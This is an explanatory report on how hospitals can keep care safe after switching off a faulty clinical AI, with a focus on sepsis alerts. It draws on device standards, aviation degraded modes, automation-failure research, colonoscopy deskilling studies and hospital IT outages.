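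All of these fallbacks depended on software detecting the fault. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), they responded to problems such as crashes and missing data. A laboratory value that arrives on time but in the wrong unit might not trigger any of them.

### Devices that control treatment

Some medical devices measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves. The international standard for these *closed-loop* devices is IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). It covers controllers that use neural networks as well as simpler ones, and includes requirements for a *fallback mode*, the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends following the standard.

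In the guidance's example, a sensor disconnects from a device delivering a drug. The device warns the user and continues to give the drug at a preset level. It also shows how much it has given, why it changed modes and how to fix the problem. The user must be able to take over safely, and the manufacturer should test whether users can do so.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump normally adjusts a patient's background insulin using a glucose sensor. If it loses reliable sensor readings, it can deliver a fixed rate based on the patient's recent needs for up to 90 minutes. After that, it returns to manual mode, which uses rates the patient and their clinician programmed in advance.

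This works because most people with type 1 diabetes need a fairly predictable amount of background insulin. Sepsis advice has no equivalent default, because telling clinicians that every patient has sepsis would be useless and telling them that nobody has it would be dangerous. A dosing tool is closer to the pump, since it could fall back to the pharmacy's standard dosing table, though a standard dose may be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

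A hospital that temporarily restricts its AI or switches to a simple rule should decide when that arrangement expires, so that it doesn't stay in place for months. The hospital should also test whether staff can take over, as the FDA recommends for devices.

### Aircraft control laws

Modern Airbus airliners have a planned series of degraded modes, called control laws. Under *normal law*, the flight computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. If they lose information they need, they change to *alternate law*, which has fewer protections. Under *direct law*, the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The aircraft can't stop in flight, so the pilot must be able to fly it in every mode.

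Air France flight 447 shows how dangerous the change to a degraded mode can be. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, a control mode that does not prevent stalls. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was stalling. All 228 people on board died. French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew had failed to recognise the stall.

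The aircraft returned control to the pilots at a confusing moment, and they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. A hospital could make the same mistake by removing sepsis alerts from a busy ward without telling anyone.

In other ways, a hospital is different from an aircraft. Flight computers compare several sensors and can detect a disagreement almost immediately, whereas a hospital may have only one result from one laboratory. Only two or three pilots need to know which mode the aircraft is in, but a hospital has to tell hundreds of staff that the mode has changed, including those who start work later. But clinicians on a ward usually have more time than pilots. A nurse who is unsure about a patient can repeat the measurements or call a doctor, so clinicians can manage with a simpler degraded mode than pilots need.

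### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a way to use a complex controller without trusting it completely. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, well-tested one stands ready. A separate monitor switches to the simple controller if the machine gets close to a state from which the simple controller couldn't bring it back to safety.

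This approach is attractive for AI because the monitor only has to detect when the machine is approaching danger, without diagnosing why the complex controller is failing.

A machine's speed or temperature shows whether it is close to a limit, but nothing on a ward gives a similar warning for sepsis alerts, and the hospital may not know for two weeks that the AI has missed a patient. Engineers also can't prove in advance how clinicians will behave, as they can with a simple controller. Clinicians vary in skill, and they may get worse at spotting sepsis after years of relying on alerts.

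Dosing advice suits Simplex better. The software can compare the AI's dose with a maximum that pharmacists have set for the patient's weight and kidney function, and show the standard dosing table if the dose exceeds it. The FDA recommends similar limits for closed-loop devices. For instance, a device that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its level in air. The maximum dose would stop the worst overdoses but not underdoses, and it would fail if the patient's recorded weight were wrong.

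### When data display is the wrong safe state

Data-display-only mode is the right safe state when clinicians can trust the chart, can still do the task themselves, and have time to take over before patients are harmed. The sepsis feature meets these conditions after the unit change, but other tools and faults may not.

Even if the chart contains errors that clinicians can't recognise, the hospital may not have to abandon all of it. If only the creatinine results are wrong, staff can hide or mark them, ask the laboratory to repeat urgent tests and keep using everything else. If the software is mixing up patients, or an attacker may have changed records, the ward needs its downtime procedures.

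Data display also fails when an AI has taken over a task from staff. Suppose a hospital lets an AI clear 60 normal chest X-rays a day without a radiologist. If each takes a radiologist five minutes, switching off the AI creates five hours of extra work a day. The images are on the screen, but nobody is available to read them, and after two days 120 are waiting. This hospital needs an arrangement with outside radiologists, a second validated tool or a plan to postpone less urgent scans.

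The effect of switching off recommendations can be less obvious when people still make the final decision. In Kaiser Permanente's programme, remote nurses reviewed patients whose AI score passed a threshold. Without the scores, they would still have every patient's data but no practical way to choose whom to review across 19 hospitals. A simple early-warning score could be a better fallback than data alone. The UK's NEWS2, for example, uses measurements such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, so a change in laboratory units wouldn't affect it.

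A hospital should review its choice of degraded mode whenever it reorganises work around an AI. Data display may be a safe fallback when a tool is introduced, but not after the hospital reassigns the staff who used to do the tool's work.

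## What clinicians see in data-display-only mode

A hospital that chooses data display as its fallback has to decide, item by item, what counts as data. A blood pressure reading counts, unlike a sepsis alert, but charts also contain coloured numbers, arrows, sorted lists and written summaries, and some of these imply advice. It is best to settle these cases in advance, because the designated lead won't have time to do so during an overnight shutdown.

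### Telling data from recommendations

Three questions are enough for most items.

| Question | What it applies to | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Would the item change if the disabled model's output changed? | Everything on the screen | Remove it |
| Does it suggest what to suspect, decide or do for this patient? | The product that the lead is switching off | Remove it |
| Does it misread the data behind the fault? | Everything on the screen | Correct or hide it |

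IT staff can test which other parts of the screen depend on the AI's score. They open the chart of a fictitious patient, change the score from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing any measurements, and see what else changes.

The question about suggestions covers only the product the lead is switching off, because hospitals have other tools that also give advice. A drug-allergy warning based on hand-written rules, for example, has its own owner and switch, and a broken sepsis model is no reason to turn it off.

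The question about misread data matters when the fault began outside the model. In the running example, the laboratory's change of units could also make a simple trend arrow misleading. An unchanged lactate would appear to drop from 36 to 4, and the arrow would point down as if the patient were recovering. The hospital would have to hide any arrow that compares results from before and after the change.

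### The hard cases

| Item | What can stay | What should go |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A score that nurses can work out by hand, if the ward already uses it | The AI's score and the reasons listed beside it |
| Sorted list | Order by bed, name or arrival time | Order by AI score, or a list without the "low-risk" patients |
| Red highlighting | Values outside the laboratory's normal range | Values that the model picked out |
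| Trend arrow | A comparison of past measurements | A forecast by the disabled product |
| AI-written summary | One from a separate tool that doesn't use the disabled model's output | One from the disabled product |
| Preselected order | The hospital's standard order set | Tests, drugs or doses that the AI chose for this patient |

Data-display-only mode hides both the AI score and the reasons listed beside it. Each reason may be a real measurement, such as a fast heart rate, but the model selects which ones to show, so a nurse who sees three signs of infection listed together has in effect received the alert. The measurements themselves stay in their usual places. A hand-calculated score such as NEWS2 can also stay if the ward already uses it. If the hospital turns that score on only to replace the AI, it is using a simple rule as its fallback and should test that rule as a fallback.

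Even a number displayed on its own works as an instruction if a protocol attaches an action to it. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals about "de facto recommender systems", such as a diagnostic tool linked to a protocol that requires a particular treatment. Hospitals should therefore search their protocols for mentions of the AI's score. A rule such as "call the doctor if the score is above 0.6" will never apply once the score is gone, so nurses need another rule.

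A list that leaves some patients out can act as a recommendation. If a page called "patients to review" normally shows only the 20 patients with alerts, it should either show all 200 patients after the switch-off or disappear, because an empty page would suggest that nobody needs a review.

Red highlighting is acceptable when it marks values outside the normal range, because the same rule applies to every patient and clinicians still have to interpret the value. The hospital must check that the range and the result use the same units, or the chart will mark the wrong values.

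Highlighting that came from the model should be removed, even if staff know that the model is faulty. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports laboratory experiments in which people categorised shapes with help from automated cues. They processed information less efficiently when the cues were wrong than when they were right, and the cues influenced them more when the task was difficult. Sorting shapes is very different from clinical work, but on a ward a wrong highlight could do the most harm in difficult cases.

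AI-written summaries are the hardest case. Part of a summary may be copied from the notes and part inferred, and the reader can't easily tell them apart. A summary that ends with "continue antibiotics" is clearly a recommendation, but one that omits a fever could influence a doctor just as much. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI takes over every stage of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying an action.

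If the summaries come from the product the lead is switching off, they should all be removed. If a separate tool writes them, staff need to check whether it reads the sepsis score or past alerts, because if it does, a summary might still include "the sepsis tool rated her low risk". If it doesn't, the summaries can stay, since doctors may need them to get through long records.

A standard order set can keep the boxes it ticks for every patient, because the hospital's clinicians chose them and a clinician has to decide to open the set. Boxes that the AI ticked for a particular patient should be unticked. A dose field should be empty or contain the hospital's standard dose, never the AI's last suggestion.

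### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a more general way to describe how much of a task a machine does, by dividing the task into four stages.

| Stage | What the automation does | Clinical example | In data-display-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Brings new laboratory results into the chart | Continues |
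| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment | Estimates the risk of sepsis | The AI's part stops |
| Decision selection | Chooses or suggests an action | Suggests an antibiotic | The AI's part stops |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | Adjusts an infusion pump | Needs a separate safe state |

Each stage can be automated to a different level. Software might offer a doctor several antibiotics, suggest one, or order one unless the doctor objects. The stages are largely independent, so a doctor can diagnose a patient unaided and then let software choose the treatment.

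A sepsis alert mainly automates analysis, and a linked order set also automates the choice of action. Data-display-only mode removes both, so the software still acquires information but doesn't analyse it. Research on automation failures suggests that the bigger risk comes after the analysis stage, when software starts to choose actions.

### What happens when automation fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack theory, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expect people to perform better with more automation while it works, but worse when it fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

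The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated, then checked whether people's results improved or worsened as automation increased. It measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if results improve at every step towards more automation and −1 if they worsen at every step.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
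| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation of decisions or actions. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of automation.

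The analysis also can't show how much worse people performed, because it used rankings rather than the size of each effect. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts (pilots, air traffic controllers or drone operators) in only three.

In experiments where automation failed unexpectedly, people had more trouble taking over a task when the automation had been doing more of it. Switching off a clinical AI's recommendations also makes people resume work that software was helping with. If the same pattern holds on wards, doctors who have let a tool choose doses will find its loss harder than nurses who have only used highlighted results. A hospital could then give those doctors more support, such as a printed dosing table. A deliberate shutdown may differ from the experiments, though, because a designated lead can warn staff beforehand.

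Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved and their performance in failure tasks didn't get worse. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results may not apply to complex work.

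Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation never failed in the simulator study. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automation kept guiding the crews through test procedures. This is a good objection, because studying crews who still have the automation's help reveals little about what happens when they lose it. There were also only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the theory. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and regard the question as open.

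In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to keep aircraft apart in simulated air traffic control, using automation that sometimes failed. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, it moved aircraft apart automatically. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

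The students who had only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. This supports the idea that people recover better if they have kept making the decisions themselves, though the participants were again students and used the software for only 90 minutes.

### Information without recommendations

If people recover better from losing an AI's information than from losing its decisions, hospitals might prefer AI that never recommends anything. Lawton and colleagues describe the Shared CAIRE project, which used mock consultations at NHS hospitals to compare one such design with no AI and with four designs that recommended or agreed a decision. The 21 clinicians ranged from trainees with two years' experience in their specialty to consultants, and each saw three patients played by actors. The decision was whether to start insulin in diabetes care, and whether to advise a caesarean in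 obstetrics.

The AI was a mock-up with prewritten answers. Each consultation used one of six models of support:

| Model | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommended a treatment |
| 3. No recommendation | Highlighted relevant information and risk figures |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Did both |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talked to the patient and agreed a decision for the clinician to approve or reject |
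| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talked to the patient, then gave the clinician the conversation and a recommendation before the consultation |

In interviews, the clinicians generally preferred the model that gave information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures they would otherwise have had to look up, but wanted to know where the numbers came from. Several felt that a recommendation on its own made a complicated decision look simple.

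One obstetric doctor saw a woman whose scar from an earlier caesarean made a vaginal birth unsafe. The AI recommended a vaginal birth without giving reasons. The doctor disagreed, but said afterwards, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." When the AI had already agreed a decision with the patient, every clinician chose to see the patient rather than just approve the decision. All of them expected to be held liable if a patient came to harm.

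Lawton and colleagues say AI tools should give information rather than recommendations until the UK changes its product liability law. They argue that a clinician could currently bear all the liability for a mistake that the AI helped to cause. But information alone wasn't always neutral. One clinician described merely passing on the AI's facts to patients in two consultations, including one in which the AI made no recommendation.

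The study is too small to show which model is safest for patients. It covered 63 consultations, or about 10 for each model. If one model led to a bad decision in 10% of consultations and another in 20%, a study would need about 200 consultations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The design also makes the models hard to compare. Each clinician used three models with three different patients, so a model might seem worse only because it came with a harder case. In each specialty, the AI's prepared advice followed clinical guidance for one patient, contradicted it for another and oversimplified the third. Because the advice was wrong or simplistic in two of the three cases, recommendations look worse than they would with a more accurate tool.

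Outside clinicians then reviewed transcripts of the consultations. They agreed with 73% of the outcomes and rated 10% of the consultations below expectations. The published ratings aren't broken down by model, and 25% of the reviews covered consultations with the sixth model, while only 6% covered consultations with no AI.

Preferences also do not show whether patients are safer. *Using simulated clinical decision-making to evaluate the benefits of AI tools* (Lyell, Susanto and Magrabi) describes a chain in which a tool must provide useful new information, which must improve decisions, then care, and finally patients' outcomes. Shared CAIRE mostly studied the early part of that chain.

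The traditional model, which has no AI, is the closest match to data-display-only mode. The model that clinicians preferred is different because its risk figures came from the AI and would disappear when the lead switched the AI off. The study is therefore more useful to people designing new AI tools than to hospitals deciding what to show after a switch-off.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions as well as preferences. In an online experiment, 35 surgeons, doctors and advanced practice providers worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children under time pressure, deciding whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI for some cases, saw a simulated AI's synthesis of the patient's information for others, and got both the synthesis and a recommendation for the rest. The recommendations were right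 75% of the time.

Participants made more correct decisions with the synthesis and recommendation together than with no AI. The synthesis alone didn't produce a significant improvement, but its results also didn't differ significantly from those of the synthesis with the recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. It does suggest that switching off a useful tool can worsen decisions, even if a quarter of its recommendations are wrong.

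Some participants used the recommendation to check their own decision, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. Staff will probably be similarly divided when a hospital switches a tool off, with some relieved and others feeling they have lost a safety check.

Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment on nutrition decisions. Online participants learned more when they saw only the AI's explanations than when they had no AI, but they learned nothing extra if they also got a recommendation after making their own choice. This could help explain why people who use AI only for information find it easier to manage without it.

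### When no alert looks like good news

After a switch-off, as in an outage, clinicians may still find the lack of an alert reassuring. In the running example, that reassurance is justified while the feature works, because only 0.8 of the 180 patients a day without an alert have sepsis, or about 1 in 225. After the switch-off, none of the 200 patients has an alert, and 4 of them have sepsis, or 1 in 50. A nurse who still finds an empty alert box as reassuring as before would underestimate the risk by a factor of 4.5.

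If some staff make this mistake, the hospital might catch 1.2 sepsis cases a day instead of 1.8. That loss of 0.6 true-case equivalents a day would cancel almost two-thirds of the gain from switching off the faulty feature.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes *automation bias*, in which clinicians accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for other evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. If a tool appears only when it detects a problem, staff may treat a missing alert as advice that the patient is well, although the two aren't quite the same. According to the article, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do and they are at the end of a shift. All three could easily be true of a nurse at 6 a.m. who hasn't heard about the switch-off.

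A status light can mislead clinicians. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the screen still showed the automation as active when it missed a conflict. Hospitals that use a green signal for "nothing to report" should make sure it disappears as soon as the recommendations stop.

### What the screen should show

In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens argued that transparency can reduce the problems people have when automation fails, because it helps them understand the situation. After a kill switch turns off the AI's recommendations, clinicians need to know what has stopped, how far they can trust the remaining data and what to do if something looks wrong.

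| Element | Example | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent notice | "Sepsis alerts are off. No alert does not mean low risk." | A pop-up that disappears after one click |
| Time of the change | "Off since 02:10 Thursday. Alerts may have been wrong since Monday." | Giving only the time of the switch-off |
| Source and age of each value | "Creatinine 88 µmol/L, main laboratory, blood taken 23:40" | Counting the age from when the result arrived |
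| Missing data | "Not measured", "awaiting result" or "no data received since 01:15" | A blank, a zero or an old value that looks current |
| Way to report a problem | A button that sends the patient, time and screen to the technical owner | An inbox that nobody reads at night |

The notice should appear where staff are used to seeing the alert or score. It should also appear on phones and patient lists. Clinicians shouldn't have to click to acknowledge it every time they open a chart, because that would replace one unnecessary alert with another. If the lead has switched off the feature for only some patients, each chart should show whether that patient still has alerts.

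People who start work later also need to see the notice, because the day staff may never read a message sent at 2:10 a.m. If the feature stays off for weeks, everyone will probably start to overlook the notice, so the nurse in charge should also mention at each handover that the feature is off and how staff should look for sepsis.

The notice needs to give both the time the fault began and the time the recommendations were switched off, because a doctor reading Tuesday's notes on Thursday has to know that the alerts those notes relied on may already have been wrong. If nobody knows when the fault began, the notice should make that clear.

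The age of a result matters more when no software is monitoring for changes. A normal lactate from ten hours ago is weak evidence that a patient is well now. For the same reason, the chart should distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result is late. A nurse may need to ask for the first test and call the laboratory about the second.

If the hospital has hidden a value because it is unreliable, the chart should show that reason instead of leaving a gap. Otherwise a doctor might assume that nobody had done the test, order it again, and get another unreliable result.

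Clinicians may be the first to notice that the data display is also wrong or that a recommendation is still appearing, so the report button should work from any chart and take only a few seconds to use. Reports that suggest patients' data are mixed up should go straight to the designated lead, who may need to start the downtime procedures.

The hospital can cheaply test the whole screen before it has to use data-display-only mode. Staff who know nothing about the test look at a fictitious patient's chart in that mode for ten seconds, then estimate how likely the patient is to have sepsis and explain why. If any of them cite the lack of an alert as a reason not to worry, the notice isn't clear enough.

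## How care holds up without recommendations

A clear data display is little use if nobody can do the work the AI was doing. After a switch-off, care can get worse because clinicians have lost skills they no longer practise, the hospital has reassigned the staff who did the task, or people wait for an alert before they act. The running example assumes that clinicians without the AI catch 1.8 of the 4 daily sepsis cases, and any of these problems would lower that number.

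### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. During this examination, an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this help once they were used to it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

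The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations in the three months or so before the AI arrived with those on AI-off days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

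| Period | Examinations | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI concentrate less when it is off.

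The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that the heavier workload alone may have tired doctors and led them to find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors this experienced could lose a skill within three months. The extra patients may also have been healthier, since they had been able to wait.

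Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't make clear whether chance alone decided which patients were in the later AI-off group. The study also has no data on withdrawal time, or how long the doctor spends looking while pulling the camera out. If doctors hurried because they had grown used to the AI's help, that would still be an effect of the AI, but hurrying because of the longer patient list would not.

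The results from days when the AI was on also suggest that something else had changed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower both of the later rates. A loss of skill could also lower both, but only if it outweighed the AI's benefit.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another objection that seems weaker, which is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures not falling significantly. But one of them, the average number of adenomas found per examination, also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, hardly changed, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed a large fall.

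The study is a good reason to check for lost skill, but it can't show how much of the decline the AI caused. In a reply to letters about the study, three of its authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach firm conclusions.

### Other clinicians who lost an AI

A larger study found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

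| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The study also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to miss.

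Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. If so, any loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in doctors who also kept using an AI for some of their patients. That study followed one centre for three years, with the AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

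Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in an emergency. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three senior radiologists to stop using an AI that had helped them find lung nodules for about 26 months. The radiologists then reread 980 chest scans that they had first read before the AI was introduced. They had originally reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans. This fell to 26.5% just after they stopped using the AI, then rose to 43.2% after three months without it.

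The study had no independent check on which nodules were real, so this apparent sharp fall and recovery may not reflect a change in accuracy. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 millimetres or less, which are usually harmless. The radiologists did the first reading as part of normal work and the other two for a study, so they may have approached them differently. The rate also rose above its original level, which suggests that something besides their skill was changing.

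The Norwegian study could easily have missed a short dip like this, because its average examination after the AI was removed took place four to six months later than its average examination with the AI. The first few days matter most for a hospital that has just switched off a faulty tool.

These studies all involve finding things in images, so their results may not apply to nurses looking for sepsis. If clinicians in the running example had a similar loss and became a fifth worse at finding sepsis, they would catch about 1.4 cases a day instead of 1.8. Switching off the faulty feature would still be better than leaving it on, but the gain would fall from 0.96 true-case equivalents a day to about 0.58.

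### Waiting for the alert

Clinicians can also do worse without having lost any skill. A nurse may still be able to recognise sepsis but have stopped looking for it because the software has checked first for two years. Osmani raises the possibility that the Polish doctors similarly changed their habits rather than lost their ability.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that a breast scan showed no cancer. The readers were less likely to look at the cancer, and looked at it for less time. After a switch-off, a nurse could make the same mistake by taking a missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

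Staff who have lost the habit of looking for a condition need different help from staff who never learned to find it. A notice on the screen and a phone call may be enough to get an experienced nurse looking for sepsis again, but they won't help a nurse who trained after the AI arrived and has never had to find sepsis without it. A hospital should therefore find out how many of its staff have only worked with the AI.

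Some loss of practice may be acceptable if care improves. In a letter about the Polish study, under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors whose AI spots polyps may put more effort into examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off. They recommend scheduled practice without the AI and separate checks of performance with and without it.

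These are sensible suggestions, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough. Mori told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

### Staff for the manual work

A hospital can't replace the AI's hourly checks of the 200 patients in the running example with checks by nurses. If a nurse needs three minutes to check one patient's chart for signs of sepsis, checking all 200 would take 10 hours of nursing time. To repeat this every hour, the hospital would need ten nurses on duty at all times who did nothing else.

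Realistically, nurses have to check most patients less often. If they check everyone every four hours and the 20 most worrying patients every hour, the checks take 78 hours of nursing time a day, or just over three nurses on duty around the clock. The hospital has to decide whether to bring in extra nurses or have its existing ones postpone other work.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby, an Oxford computer scientist, wrote the paper for British financial firms, which often name human oversight as their protection if an AI fails. He thinks human oversight works only if the firm has people to do the task who can still do it without the AI and who practise often enough. He calls a fallback that doesn't meet these conditions "fictional".

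The paper sorts AI tools by how easily an organisation could manage without them:

- **Substitutable:** another model or supplier could take over in an acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** people or simpler software could do the work, though less well.
- **Irreducible:** nothing else could do it, so the service stops when the AI stops.

A tool can move from the second group to the third without any change to its software. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm introduces an AI assistant for customers and keeps a call centre that could take over. If the firm later cuts the call centre to save money, it no longer has a fallback, even though its documents still list one.

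The argument is convincing for work that an AI has taken over completely, such as clearing X-rays that no radiologist sees. It is too strong for sepsis alerts, because in the running example nurses and doctors do better than the faulty feature even with no extra staff. An underfunded fallback can be good enough to justify switching off a bad tool, but not to keep care at its usual standard for weeks.

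Shelby's paper is a reasoned proposal rather than a study, so it gives no figures for how many fallbacks would fail.

### What computer outages can teach

Hospitals have much more experience with losing whole computer systems than with losing recommendations alone. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

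*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to find which US hospitals' services stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. The team judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services it examined were directly involved in patient care, such as systems for viewing medical scans or monitoring unborn babies. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

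The study measured lost services, not harm to patients. The scans also couldn't show whether staff inside a hospital had found another way to reach the data.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the same night at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The group's computers crashed 8,647 times, equivalent to about 60% of its devices, and staff had to repair 729 devices by hand. The record system kept running, and nurses could still give medication using recently issued mobile phones. ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours.

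| Time on July 19 | What happened at ECU Health |
|---|---|
| 1:30 a.m. | Staff report the first crashes |
| 1:38 a.m. | The reports reach the IT department |
| 3:40 a.m. | The IT executive on call hears about them |
| 5:30 a.m. | The main command centre opens |
| 8:20 a.m. | All staff get an email about the response |

Dennis and colleagues call the delay in telling leaders a missed opportunity. Notice of a switch-off could easily be delayed too. If the designated lead stopped the sepsis alerts at 1:30 a.m. and staff learned of it from an email nearly seven hours later, many night nurses would have worked most of their shift without knowing the alerts were off.

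Phone calls worked better. ECU Health's clinical informaticists, who link IT with the wards, called every unit manager, or the nurse in charge if the manager was unavailable, and then went to the wards to help. Some staff had read about the outage on social media and feared a cyberattack, and the informaticists could tell them what had happened. Later that day, the hospitals had to warn staff about scammers posing as IT workers. Nurses therefore need a way to check that a message about the AI is genuine, such as a known number to call back.

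The account comes from people who helped run the response. They say care continued much as usual, which is encouraging, but they report no data on patients' outcomes.

Losing recommendations should be far less harmful than a full system outage, because staff can still see the data. But it is harder to notice, because staff may assume that no alert was needed. Outage studies therefore probably overstate the harm of a switch-off and understate the risk that staff won't know about it.

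Outages also show how long a fallback may have to last. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that use downtime procedures after a successful cyberattack. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes how the 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 80 NHS hospitals and led them to divert ambulances and cancel operations. It also notes that there was little data on how such attacks affect patient care. If attackers have compromised a vendor's model, neighbouring hospitals may lose the same tool at the same time and have no nurses to lend.

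### Assessing dependency and writing the procedure

The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to assess how much they depend on each AI tool before it goes live, then every year or whenever its role changes. The assessment covers how critical the tool is, what happens without it, how quickly something else could replace it, and whether staff have lost the skill to do the task themselves. The council calls this loss *skill atrophy* and considers it especially insidious because it gradually makes the manual fallback worse.

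Hospitals should estimate the effect of losing the tool for an hour, a day, three days and a week. For the running example's sepsis feature, compared with a feature that works normally, the estimates would be:

| Time without the feature | Extra missed cases | Nursing time for manual checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.06 | 10 hours, for the first full round |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 78 hours |
| 3 days | 4.2 | 234 hours |
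| 1 week | 9.8 | 546 hours |

The figures for missed cases are based on the assumption that manual checks find nothing extra, so good checks should lower them. But the table is also based on the optimistic assumption that nurses work as well on the seventh day as on the first.

According to the council's guide, how long staff must be able to keep the manual procedure going depends on the tool's *recovery time objective*, the hospital's target for restoring it. The repair may take longer than the target, so a hospital that expects one within three days should also know what it would do if the outage lasts into a second week.

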